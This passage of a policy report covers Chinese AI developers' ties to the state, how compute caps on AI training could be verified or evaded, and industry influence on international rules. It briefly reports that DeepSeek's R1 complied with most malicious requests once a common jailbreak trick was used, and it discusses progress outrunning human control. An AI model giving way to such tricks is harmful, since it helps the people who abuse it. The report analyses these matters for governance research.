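| DeepSeek | Private, controlled by its founder | Access to its models, plus investors' money | A national AI fund holds voting shares |
| Alibaba | Listed in New York and Hong Kong | Online shopping and cloud computing | A state fund owns 1% of a media subsidiary, and cities buy its cloud services |
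| ByteDance | Private, owned by investors, its founder and staff | Advertising and shopping on apps such as Douyin | A state-owned company holds 1% of a key subsidiary |
| Moonshot | Private, with Alibaba as an early backer | Subscriptions and access to its Kimi models | Little on the public record |
| Zhipu | Listed in Hong Kong since January 2026 | Models installed on customers' own computers | City governments' funds have invested, and public bodies buy from it |
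| MiniMax | Listed in Hong Kong since January 2026 | Consumer apps, sold mostly abroad | Little government business on the public record |
| Huawei | Private, owned by staff through a union | Network equipment, phones and chips | State telecom companies and public bodies are large customers |

None of these companies publishes figures for sales to the army.

DeepSeek's cheap models surprised Silicon Valley in early 2025. The company grew out of a hedge fund run by Liang Wenfeng, who held nearly 90% of DeepSeek until June 2026. That month it raised $7.4 billion, about $3 billion of it from Liang, according to Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China’s most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise*. Most outside investors had to put their money into a partnership that Liang manages and leave it there for five years. They have no voting rights, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside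 money for the first time at a $50 billion valuation* (2026).

The exception was a government-backed AI fund, which invested about $150 million directly and kept its voting rights. The Paypers' *DeepSeek raises USD 7 bln in debut funding round* reports that the fund was also exempt from the five-year rule, though Reuters, which reported these terms, could not verify them. At a $50 billion valuation, the fund's stake is about 0.3%. The fund had at one point planned to lead the round, so Liang seems to have had some room to bargain. In October DeepSeek raised nearly $16 billion more, and The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* reports that some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions took part.

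The smaller developers need outside money more. In the first half of 2025 Zhipu lost about 2.4 billion yuan on revenue of about 190 million. It depends on investors to cover its losses, and these have included funds owned by cities such as Hangzhou.

### How the party-state steers a company

Since August 2023, developers have had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public. ByteDance, Zhipu and MiniMax were in the first group to receive approval. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that officials were testing models' answers to politically sensitive questions. The rules let Beijing block a release, but they exempt models that a company develops without offering them to the public, and they do not limit how large a model a company may train.

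The state can also buy a small stake with special rights, often called a golden share. In 2021 a company owned by state bodies, including a fund of the internet regulator, bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. ByteDance says the arrangement concerns only its services in China.

Chinese law requires companies to let party members on their staff form a party organisation. In April 2018 regulators ordered ByteDance to close Neihan Duanzi, a popular joke-sharing app. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, publicly apologised, promised to strengthen the party's role in the company, and said he would increase its content reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000. It is hard to tell how much the company's party committee had to do with this, since the order came from regulators.

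Public money gives the government another means of control. In November 2025 Reuters reported that Beijing had told new data centres with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips, and that projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign ones.

Finally, the authorities can restrict travel. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that officials had advised leading AI entrepreneurs not to visit the United States, partly because they might reveal confidential information. The Information reported soon afterwards that some DeepSeek staff had to hand in their passports.

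### Stopping the largest listing in history

Ant Group, the payments and lending company founded by Alibaba's Jack Ma, shows how fast Beijing can act. Ant was due to start trading in Shanghai and Hong Kong on 5 November 2020, after raising at least $34 billion in what would have been the largest stock market listing ever. It had made a profit of about 22 billion yuan in the first half of that year.

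On 24 October Ma gave a speech accusing Chinese banks of a pawnshop mentality and criticising regulators. On 2 November the regulators summoned him and published draft rules requiring online lenders to put up at least 30% of the money for loans they made jointly with banks. Ant was keeping only about 2% of its loans on its own books. The Shanghai exchange suspended Ant's listing the next day, and Ant shelved its Hong Kong listing. The Wall Street Journal later reported that Xi Jinping had personally decided to halt the share sale. Ant had to restructure, and in 2023 regulators fined it 7.1 billion yuan.

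The regulators had a good reason to intervene, because Ant collected fees on loans while banks bore nearly all the losses when borrowers defaulted. This arrangement resembles the hazard externality in an AI race. But the timing suggests that Ma's speech mattered too. No company lawsuit delayed the decision, whereas Anthropic's lawsuits against the Pentagon have lasted most of 2026.

The crackdown on technology companies also made investors wary of China, and Beijing later changed its approach. In February 2025 Xi invited Ma and Liang to a meeting with private entrepreneurs and encouraged them to expand. Because Beijing wants its AI companies to grow, it will be slower to use its powers against them.

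### Profit, ambition and policy

Most of the time, Chinese developers behave like companies competing for customers. In May 2024, after DeepSeek released a very cheap model, Alibaba cut the price of one of its models by 97%. In 2026, DeepSeek made permanent a 75% discount on V4 Pro, its most powerful model at the time. According to The Decoder, the discount made V4 Pro about 11 times cheaper than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for the text a customer sends and 35 times cheaper for the text the model writes.

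DeepSeek and its peers also release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. This wins them developers who would not pay for a closed system, as NDTV Profit's *16 AI Models In One Month* explains. But Liang does not seem to be mainly after profit, since he told investors that he prioritises research towards artificial general intelligence (AI that can match human thinking) over short-term earnings. The five-year rule protects him from investors who want DeepSeek to charge more, much as voting control protects Anthropic's founders.

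The government gains from open models as well. Xi promoted them at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026 and later proposed a shared open-source community for the BRICS countries, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Because this policy suits both the companies and the state, we can't tell from it whose interests come first.

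Cases where profit and policy conflict are more informative. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that the authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips. DeepSeek had so much trouble with the chips that it went back to Nvidia's for training and had to delay the launch. Beijing also held back Nvidia chips that Chinese companies had ordered. In both cases companies' business suffered so that China would depend less on American suppliers. That aim is largely about security. In an article quoted by the Russian news site The Insider, the state security minister, Chen Yixin, called AI a new arena of strategic rivalry between great powers and complained about American chip controls.

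### Claims about the army

American officials go further and say the companies help China's military. In January 2025 the US government put Zhipu on its trade blacklist, claiming it had helped modernise the Chinese military. Zhipu said the decision had no factual basis. That June an unnamed US official told Reuters that DeepSeek was willingly supporting China's military and intelligence operations. DeepSeek did not answer Reuters' questions. In November the Financial Times described a White House memo claiming that Alibaba had helped the military target the United States. Alibaba called the claims completely false.

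Procurement records provide some independent evidence. Reuters found a dozen tenders from 2025 in which Chinese army bodies mentioned DeepSeek, but only one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen models. The tenders show that the army wants to use DeepSeek's models, but not that DeepSeek helped, because anyone can download the models. Researchers linked to the army had adapted Meta's Llama in the same way. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* (2025) claims that all of China's most advanced developers are civilian, with few or no military links. It offers little evidence for this, and the tenders suggest that the army is interested in their work.

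In September 2026 the FBI and two other US agencies also accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract the abilities of American models through distillation, in which a developer trains its model on another model's answers. Anthropic had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in February of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to do this. China's commerce ministry called the agencies' claims groundless and said many AI companies use distillation, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). If the accusations are true, the companies were evading American developers' terms of use to save money on training, which looks more like the behaviour of a company chasing profit than of a military programme.

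### Promises on safety

In May 2024 Zhipu signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, and MiniMax joined later. The signatories promised to define the level of risk they would not accept, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. This is the strictest promise any Chinese developer is known to have made. The signatories were supposed to publish their plans for meeting the commitments by February 2025. In December 2025 METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, listed 12 companies that had published such plans, none of them Chinese.

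The more widely supported Chinese commitments require less. In December 2024, 17 companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Huawei, promised through an industry alliance to set up safety teams, test their models and share information about risks, but they did not name a danger level at which they would stop.

Outsiders can check little of this. The Future of Life Institute gave Zhipu and DeepSeek failing grades for safety in July 2025. It acknowledged that its scoring rewarded public disclosure, which is less common among Chinese companies, and that these companies rely less on voluntary rules because the state already regulates them. DeepSeek did publish safety tests of its R1 model in *Nature* that September, and reported that users could get round the model's safeguards fairly easily. An American government test the same month found that R1 complied with 94% of malicious requests when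 testers used a common trick to evade its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. The testing agency belongs to a government competing with China, but its finding is consistent with DeepSeek's own.

### What Beijing says about slowing down

When Dario Amodei called for slower AI development in September 2026, he also asked Washington to tighten chip controls and stop distillation, which he wrote would significantly widen the American lead over the next three to five years. China's foreign ministry replied on 14 September that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance of AI. The state newspaper China Daily compared the plan to a club that had drafted its membership rules before announcing the guest list, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*. Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates*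 (2026) noted that the same American companies were still adding computing power and preparing to sell shares.

Chinese engineers were just as suspicious. Zhang Xuanming, a researcher on Alibaba's Qwen team, wrote that those who already have resources can withstand a pause but newcomers cannot, according to Exame's *Por que pesquisadores chineses não querem diminuir o ritmo do desenvolvimento* (2026). Chinese developers released 16 models that month. Companies that are behind have as much reason to object to a freeze as states that are behind. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what safety cooperation would look like while the United States restricted China's access to advanced chips.

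Beijing acknowledges the danger. On the day the foreign ministry rejected Amodei's proposal, a Chinese standards body published an updated safety framework. It warned that AI was tending towards "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems help to build better ones, and that progress might become too fast for humans to control. Xi called for AI to stay under human control in his remarks at the White House and in Shenzhen. Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". The foreign ministry wants the United Nations to have a central role in AI governance, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

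But neither Xi nor his ministries offered to slow development. In early December, Chinese government advisers again rejected a slowdown and favoured limits only on systems that go beyond what their designers intended (Kanchwala 2026, *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*). Beijing might accept a common rule that did not keep China in second place, but it has not said what such a rule would contain.

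### Easier to order, harder to believe

State control probably makes restraint easier to impose. A government that could halt Ant Group's listing two days before trading began could also stop a training run, and the developer would have little chance of fighting the order in court. But Beijing would first need rules and inspectors for training, since its licences cover services offered to the public. Some of the officials enforcing the limit might also answer to city governments that own shares in the developers.

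The same control makes it harder for outsiders to trust Chinese restraint. A 2017 law obliges Chinese organisations to help the intelligence services and keep that help secret. If Beijing ordered a company to exceed a cap, the company could hardly refuse, and foreigners might not hear about it for years, as happened with the Soviet whaling fraud. Travel limits also make it harder for staff to expose a breach abroad, as Vladimir Pasechnik exposed the Soviet germ weapons programme.

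However, Beijing would have trouble blaming a breach on a company it was known to control. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, argues that if great powers could not shut down each other's AI development, they would comply with an agreement mainly to protect their reputations. China might protect its reputation by blaming rogue operators when hundreds of small fishing boats break sanctions, but that excuse would be much less convincing for one of a few AI developers with a huge data centre.

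Foreign governments would also have more leverage over some Chinese companies than others. MiniMax earns most of its revenue abroad, and Alibaba has shareholders in New York, so both would suffer if other countries shut them out. Huawei has been under American sanctions since 2019, but by 2024 its revenue had almost returned to its earlier peak, so foreign governments have less left to threaten it with. It also makes AI chips, which would make it one of the most useful partners for a secret state programme.

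## Detecting defection: commercial products and secret state programmes

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, rivals can often slow down together only if each soon sees what the other is doing. States can hide more than companies, and they have more to fear from inspectors. Companies reveal some of what they build when they sell it, but an AI developer can also profit from a model it never sells.

### Why states turn inspectors away

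An arms race costs both sides money, so both should prefer an agreement that leaves them equally strong for less. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that fear of cheating does not fully explain why such agreements are rare, since a state could calm that fear by letting its rival inspect everything. But an inspector who confirms that a base holds no forbidden weapons may also learn how to attack it.

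In their model, a state that arms in secret pays a cost k and succeeds in any one period with probability λ. If it has not yet succeeded, the other side notices the attempt with probability τ. Success would be worth G more to the state than being caught. The agreement saves the two sides S between them, and the other side can use this saving to reward compliance. If the periods are short enough to ignore discounting, the state will comply when

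(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k

Suppose, using invented numbers, that λ is 0.1, S is 2 and k is 0.1. If the prize G is 8, the other side must have at least a 28% chance of noticing the attempt. If G is 16, it needs at least a 72% chance. Suppose also that any inspection with more than a 50% chance of success would reveal so much that the inspecting side would do better to attack. The two sides can then agree when G is 8 but not when it is 16, even though an agreement would benefit them both.

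Coe and Vaynman test this on three cases, including Iraq. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, which American officials took as evidence of hidden weapons. The office that had concealed the programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the palaces that inspectors wanted to search were his homes. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Coe and Vaynman argue that if inspections had not endangered Saddam, Iraq would have accepted them and there would have been no war in 2003. That may go too far, because Iraq planned to resume its programmes once sanctions ended, which was another reason to keep permanent inspectors out.

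Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Shipyards built battleships in the open over several years, so spies could count them without inspectors. Spies were worse at estimating the ships' tonnage, which helps explain how some over the agreed limit escaped notice. Limits on aircraft would have needed inspectors, since a factory could switch from airliners to bombers. Britain refused inspections because they would have revealed how low its stocks of war material had fallen. France might then have lost faith in the British guarantee it relied on against Germany.

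During the Cold War, the superpowers mostly limited weapons that satellites could see. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but similar talks succeeded in 1972, once satellites had improved. The INF Treaty needed inspectors because the missiles it covered were small and mobile. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. The final treaty allowed continuous monitoring of only one missile factory in each country, using a sensor that could detect banned missiles without revealing the design of permitted ones.

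Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be much less dangerous where civilian firms with no military role own the sites and a free press already reports on the country. This makes limits on companies easier to verify. A commercial data centre may be no easier to see from outside than a military one, but its government has less to lose by letting inspectors in.

### Where AI falls

Vaynman and the political scientist Tristan Volpe went on to study how much the technology itself matters. They rate a technology on how easily outsiders can tell its military form from its civilian one, and on how widely armed forces and the economy use it. If the two forms look alike, inspectors have to look more closely, and if the technology is widely used, a close look reveals many unrelated secrets. Daley (2026) applies their work to AI in *Proving the Negative*.

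Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, but the technology is confined to a few places. The same plant can enrich uranium for power stations or bombs, yet an inspector there learns little about the country's tanks or aircraft, so states have accepted intrusive inspections. In the 1970s, satellites became widespread and their civilian and military uses became hard to tell apart, as a spacecraft that could repair a satellite could also sabotage one. Soviet negotiators wanted a ban on anti-satellite weapons to cover the US Space Shuttle, the Americans refused, and the talks failed. Drones and cyber weapons are also widespread and hard to tell apart from civilian technology, and no agreement limits them.

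Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to join this last group. The same model can plan deliveries for a supermarket or an army, and both already use it. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments limit how states use AI rather than what they own. The understanding reached in Shenzhen on human involvement in military operations is a limit of that kind, but other states would probably learn of a breach only after the operation, if at all.

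A cap on training avoids part of this difficulty because it applies to civilian and military models equally. Inspectors would only have to determine whether somebody had run a very large computation, not what the model was for. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar possibility for the 1930s, when the great powers could have banned all motor vehicles so that inspectors did not have to tell lorries from tanks. That ban would have eliminated every civilian lorry. A training cap also makes civilian users give up something valuable, and governments under pressure from those users may create exemptions that inspectors then have to police.

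Daley, chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, places the computers used for training between missile silos and biotechnology in how easy they are to monitor. Thousands of chips in one place need power, cooling and a specialised supply chain, all of which leave traces. But the same chips may serve customers, scientists and intelligence agencies, so an inspector who studies how they are used learns about all three.

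### What trading gives away

Anyone can test a commercial model on the day it goes on sale, and a sudden jump in ability would raise questions about how the company trained it. Prices are a rough guide to how much computing power a model needs to run. Job advertisements show what a company is working on, and staff who leave for a rival know far more.

Outsiders can estimate the scale of a company's computing from financial filings. The $3.1 billion a month that Anthropic expected to pay SpaceXAI would rent about 2.1 million H100 chips, assuming a price of $2 per chip per hour. No government publishes its bills for a classified AI programme in such detail. Companies without public shareholders, such as ByteDance and DeepSeek, disclose much less than Anthropic.

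These clues show how much computing power a company has, but not how the company uses it. Even an unexpectedly good product would be weak evidence of a breach, because training methods keep improving. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. A company that had used three times the permitted amount could say that its researchers were a year ahead.

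### Models that stay inside the company

Developers use their models before the public can. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. It announced the results of its o3 model in December 2024 and released it in April 2025. In July 2025 it said that an experimental model had performed at gold-medal level on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems, and that it would not release anything as good at mathematics for several months.

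These examples suggest a gap of four to seven months, but they include only models that OpenAI chose to talk about. No outsider regularly measures the gap, and a company breaking a limit would have a strong reason to understate it. In the earlier example with a 1.2% yearly hazard, companies had about seven months to notice a rival's progress, and the ordinary delay before a product launch could take up all of that time.

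Until now, the need for revenue has pushed companies to release their best models fairly quickly. That pressure could weaken, because keeping a model inside the company stops rivals from copying its abilities through distillation. A model that is good at AI research may also be worth more as a private research tool than as a product, because it helps its owner build the next one. The company could still earn revenue by selling an older model.

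In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) regards such research models as one of the main ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. Training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but running a copy takes only a few. A developer that already had a model able to do AI research could therefore make progress without another large training run for inspectors to find. It would also have difficulty proving that it had given the model up, because training leaves many copies on different machines, the largest openly available models take up only about a terabyte, and nobody knows how to verify that every copy is gone.

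### Chips, power and satellite images

Large projects are hard to hide, whoever owns them. Epoch AI estimates the size of data centres partly by counting and measuring the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, and checks the results against building permits and company statements. When it launched its database of these sites in November 2025, it estimated that those covered held about 15% of the AI computing power chipmakers had delivered worldwide. Intelligence agencies have better images and can intercept messages, so they presumably know of many more sites.

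Members of the public can also notice what companies are building. In 2025 an environmental group published aerial photographs of 35 gas turbines at xAI's data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, though the company had applied for permits for only 15. A group that tried this over a military base, or in China, would probably fail.

The size of the smallest project that could break a limit depends on where the limit is set. Scher and colleagues propose banning any training run above 10²⁴ operations, which is less than DeepSeek used for its R1 model. The table assumes that H100s run at half their theoretical speed and that each uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling.

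| H100 chips | Power needed | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Total after 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 22 kilowatts | 4 years | 6% of the cap |
| 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts | 23 days | about 4 times the cap |
| 30,000 | 42 megawatts | 19 hours | about 115 times the cap |
| 100,000 | 140 megawatts | 6 hours | about 385 times the cap |

A thousand chips would cost roughly $31 million and fit in an ordinary industrial building, where a satellite would see nothing unusual. Thirty thousand would be about a tenth of the diverted chips in Epoch AI's count, so a government could in principle collect that many without officially importing any. Their power use would be noticeable, but it could be passed off as that of a steelworks or a large military base. A hundred thousand chips need as much electricity as a small city. A strict cap is therefore easier to break in secret than a loose one, although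 it leaves a wider margin of safety when everyone complies.

Recruiting researchers can also expose a secret project. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he warned Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. Barnett thinks a government would struggle to recruit leading AI researchers without anyone noticing, because so few people can advance the most capable models. Scher and colleagues put the number in the thousands or tens of thousands. But the leading companies already publish little about their methods, so a lack of publications is weaker evidence of a secret project than it was in 1942. If AI systems took over much of the research, a secret project would also need fewer researchers.

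### A plan to inspect the chips

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted a treaty to stop the development of superintelligence, possibly for decades. The United States and China would lead it, and each could veto decisions made under it.

Within 120 days, every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s (about $500,000 in 2025) would have to be in a declared site open to inspectors. Governments would update their lists of these chips every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any. A training run above 10²² operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who could examine the code and training data but not take copies away. Governments would look for undeclared chips using sales records, electricity use, intelligence and whistleblowers.

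The limit of 16 chips follows from the cap because, as the table shows, a hidden cluster of that size would need four years to reach 10²⁴ operations. But if training methods became three times as efficient each year, a model that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need about an eightieth as many after four years, and 16 chips could train it in 18 days. Scher and colleagues would therefore ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable, and check compliance partly by interviewing researchers. A ban on research is much harder to verify than a limit on chips, because a few people can work out a better method with very little equipment.

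Barnett, who works at the same institute, describes how the plan could fail. Governments that expect a limit might stockpile chips beforehand, and smuggled chips leave no reliable records. The armed forces may refuse to open their data centres, so a state with no secret programme could not prove it. Developers might learn to train a large model across many small clusters, each below the limit. If inspectors could not rely on their equipment to detect what chips were doing, governments could switch the chips off and let rivals check that they had no power, but people would then lose access to existing AI too.

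Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments are not yet willing to adopt their plan. They and Barnett believe superintelligence could cause human extinction, so they accept sacrifices that a government less sure of the danger would reject.

### Better monitoring, better spying

Daley's warnings concern limits on computing power in general, but they apply especially to a plan that lets Chinese inspectors read an American company's training code. He first warns that the evidence of compliance is often itself secret. To confirm that a training run stayed below a cap, an inspector may have to see how many chips a company has, how it connects them and how it organises its work. An inspector from a rival power could pass all of this on.

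Daley also warns that better technology can make things worse. In *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021), Vaynman argues that satellites make agreements easier because they need no permission and add nothing to what a rival already sees. Instruments inside a facility help only if their owner can show that they collect nothing beyond the agreed facts. Daley adds that AI could extract secrets from harmless-looking records, such as how often a laboratory runs experiments. A government must also consider what a rival could learn from the same records with better tools ten years later.

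The third warning is that domestic politics can block agreement on verification. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but no scientific finding showed that seven was the right number. The treaty that followed did not ban underground tests. Opponents of an AI limit could similarly treat every imaginable form of cheating as proof that verification is impossible, and each new demand for access would increase the fear of spying.

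Daley proposes instruments that show only whether a site is complying, and that let the inspected country check what the instruments recorded. Researchers have tested ways to reduce leaks of information during verification on six small tasks, but not against a government trying to defeat them. Daley also suggests starting with advance notice of large training runs instead of a cap. Notice would reduce the danger of surprise, but a country that believed a lead could become permanent would have little reason to give it.

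### Seeing a project and getting inside it

A company racing for profit has to raise money, buy chips and find customers, which makes its size visible. While companies sold their best models, their progress was visible too. If a company keeps its best model for internal research, customers see only the models it releases, and it could breach the limits while launching products as usual. Outsiders would then know about as much about the company as about a state programme of the same size, which they could also detect from its power use and cooling equipment.

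Companies are still easier to investigate. Their employees can talk to journalists, change jobs and testify in court, and regulators can demand company records. Without its own government's help, a company would struggle to silence its staff the way the Soviet government silenced Biopreparat's.

Inspectors would also learn fewer military secrets in a purely commercial data centre, but this advantage is shrinking. Some companies that have agreed to do classified work for the Pentagon also run data centres for ordinary customers. The United States could keep military work out of any building that foreign inspectors visit, but China would then have good reason to ask what was happening in the buildings inspectors could not visit.

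## Industry influence on international rules, from tobacco to AI standards

Inspectors can enforce a rule only as written. A company that persuades negotiators to set a training cap too high, or to leave out a kind of model it doesn't want restricted, can comply fully without concealing anything.

Regulatory capture occurs when a rule or regulator comes to serve the industry it should control. The economist George Stigler gave the classic account in 1971, and *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) applies his claim that "regulation is acquired by the industry" to AI. A few companies with a lot at stake will fight harder than a public whose members each lose a little. If a rule costs ten million people $5 each and earns five companies $10 million each, the companies gain as much as the public loses, but no individual loses enough to justify hiring a lobbyist.

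Stigler described companies that wanted strict rules to keep newcomers out. Later scholars also described companies that want weak rules or none. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines regulatory capture as a policy harming the public interest because industry influenced the policymakers. By this definition, a bad rule that officials devised alone is not capture, and neither is good advice from a company, which regulators often need.

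Evidence of capture has to connect what a company did to a change in the rule, and show that the change left the public worse off. Internal files that describe a plan are good evidence, and so is a company's wording that reappears in a law. The number of lobbyists or meetings is weak evidence because it measures effort rather than results. Capture does not require bribery. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) points out that it often works through the industry's greater expertise, people who move between government and company jobs, and influence over which questions officials consider.

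Industry influence is easier to establish than the public interest. The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed named 14 different goals for AI regulation, although nearly all of them wanted it to prevent harm.

### What the tobacco files contained

The tobacco industry's campaign against the World Health Organization (WHO) is the best-documented attempt to weaken an international regulator, because American lawsuits forced the companies to release millions of pages of confidential files. A committee of experts searched some of these files for the WHO and published its findings in *Tobacco Company Strategies to Undermine Tobacco Control Activities* (2000).

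The committee found that the companies saw the WHO as one of their main enemies. They tried to shrink its tobacco budget, set other UN agencies against it, and persuade poorer countries that tobacco control was a concern for rich countries. They worked through institutes and scientists without disclosing that they were paying them. *WHO says tobacco industry "used" institute to undermine its policies* (2001) describes one such institute, the International Life Sciences Institute, which ran a symposium on smoking that the industry helped finance. According to CBS News' *WHO Slams Big Tobacco's Global Tactics*, the committee also accused the companies of placing their own consultants in WHO positions.

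Senior executives had planned much of this together. Their Boca Raton Action Plan dated from late 1988, according to Time. CorpWatch's *Cigarette Firms Tried to Foil WHO, Say Investigators* quotes a memo about the plan in which Geoffrey Bible of Philip Morris complained of the WHO's "extraordinary influence on government and consumers" and wanted to "reorient their activities". He also suggested using the company's food businesses to win governments' goodwill.

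In 2000 Elisa Ong and Stanton Glantz reported in The Lancet that Philip Morris had budgeted $2 million in a single year for its response to a WHO agency's study of second-hand smoke and lung cancer. The study itself had cost between $1.5 million and $3 million over ten years.

In *WHO takes on tobacco firms in battle against smoking*, Philip Morris vice-president David Davies told Swissinfo that none of the documents showed that the company had obstructed the WHO's work, though he conceded that it had probably been too aggressive in the past. The documents do show intent and method, but they contain much less evidence of results. The committee thought it reasonable to believe that the campaign had caused significant harm, but accepted that the number of lives lost might never be known. The companies failed to stop the WHO's members from adopting a treaty, the Framework Convention on Tobacco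 Control, in 2003. It came into force in 2005.

### Keeping the industry out of the room

Article 5.3 of the tobacco convention requires governments to protect their tobacco policies from the industry's "commercial and other vested interests". Guidelines from 2008 ask officials to meet the companies only when regulation makes it necessary, to hold those meetings openly, and to refuse partnerships and gifts. The WHO had already begun to protect itself from the industry. The first inquiry made 58 recommendations. One of the main ones, according to the WHO's *Tobacco control* (2001), was to vet experts and consultants for conflicts of interest.

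It is hard to tell how well Article 5.3 works. Campaign groups publish a Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index, which scores countries from 0 (best) to 100. Of the 90 countries it covered in 2023, Brunei did best with 14. The Dominican Republic scored 100 and Switzerland 96, and neither had joined the treaty. Their scores could mean that the treaty helps, or that countries that resist the industry are more likely to join, which is the selection problem that troubled the studies of the IMF treaty. Japan, whose government owns about a third of Japan Tobacco, had joined and still scored 88.

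The Philippines applied the article more directly than most countries. In 2010 its health department and civil service commission restricted officials' contact with tobacco companies. Yet an older law kept a seat for the industry on the committee that oversees tobacco rules. A 2022 law also lowered the age for buying vaping products from 21 to 18 and moved their regulation from the food and drug agency to the trade department.

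Tobacco companies also bypassed health ministries by using trade and investment law. When Australia required plain cigarette packets in 2012, Philip Morris sued it under an investment treaty. Several governments challenged the law at the World Trade Organization, and tobacco companies paid the legal costs of some of them. Australia won every case, the last in 2020. But New Zealand delayed its own plain packets while it waited to see how the challenges went, so the failed cases still gained the companies time.

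Even the wider treaty's effect is uncertain. In 2019 Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and others reported in the BMJ that global cigarette consumption had not fallen significantly faster after 2003 than before. Their study did not isolate the effect of Article 5.3, which might have helped in some countries and failed in others.

The article is probably weakest where the government owns the tobacco industry. China's state tobacco monopoly makes more than 40% of the world's cigarettes, and it shares its leadership and offices with the agency that regulates it, so no rule about meetings can separate the two.

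### Chemical makers and drug companies

Some industries have helped build strong treaties. Chemical companies in the United States, Europe, Japan and Australia advised the negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention and opened some of their plants for trial inspections. Under the treaty, international inspectors visit private plants. The main American trade association then lobbied for ratification. The Senate approved the treaty in April 1997 by 74 votes to 26.

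The companies had commercial reasons to support the convention, which restricts members' trade in certain chemicals with countries outside it. The association estimated that if the United States stayed out, American companies could lose up to $600 million a year in sales. Few of the companies wanted to make weapons, and they wanted to avoid further scandals like the one over Western supplies to Iraq's gas programme. They also won protection for their secrets through rules on "managed access", which let a plant cover equipment or screen off documents unrelated to the inspection.

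In 1995 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections, began to negotiate a system for them. The American drug makers' association opposed routine visits to its members' plants. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft and the talks collapsed. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) attributes the rejection of one proposed verification method to concern about proprietary information.

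Chemical and drug companies had different things to lose from inspections. A chemical weapons programme needs tonnes of material, so an inspector can learn a good deal by checking quantities. A valuable microbe fits in a vial, so an inspector who takes a sample may be taking the product itself. Vaccine makers also use much the same equipment as germ weapons makers, so an innocent company might be unable to clear itself and could lose its customers' trust. The draft agreement on germ weapons also had no trade penalty large enough to make drug companies want it.

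The American government had its own reasons to reject the draft, arguing that the inspections would miss cheats and put national security at risk. In September 2001 The New York Times revealed secret American defence projects, including a small germ plant that officials had built from commercial parts to see whether anyone would notice. Inspections would have made such work harder to hide. The European Union supported the draft even though it was home to several of the largest drug companies. The industry's opposition therefore probably made the rejection easier, but it is not clear that this opposition was decisive.

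AI developers resemble the drug companies in that a thief can copy a trained model as easily as a microbe. But AI developers also sell abroad, as the chemical companies do, so a limit on AI that closed members' markets to companies from non-member countries would give them a reason to want their own country to join.

### Who writes Europe's AI standards

The EU AI Act, which became law in August 2024, sets requirements for risk management, data quality and accuracy in AI systems used in sensitive areas such as hiring and policing, but leaves the details to technical standards. Once the European Commission, the EU's executive, has approved a standard and published a reference to it, the law presumes that any company following the standard has met the corresponding requirement. This gives the people who draft the standards much of the power to decide what the law requires in practice.

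A committee called JTC 21, which two private European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, set up in 2021, drafts the standards. The two bodies do not publish its membership. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and other public sites for its report *Bias baked in* (2025) and found 143 people who claimed to take part. Of these, 55% worked for companies (54 people) or consultancies (24). Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society. The group found four current employees each from Microsoft, IBM and Huawei.

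*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, puts the committee at more than 300 experts. Assuming a total of 300, the true share from companies and consultancies could be anywhere from 26%, if the group found all of their people, to 78%, if it found all the other members.

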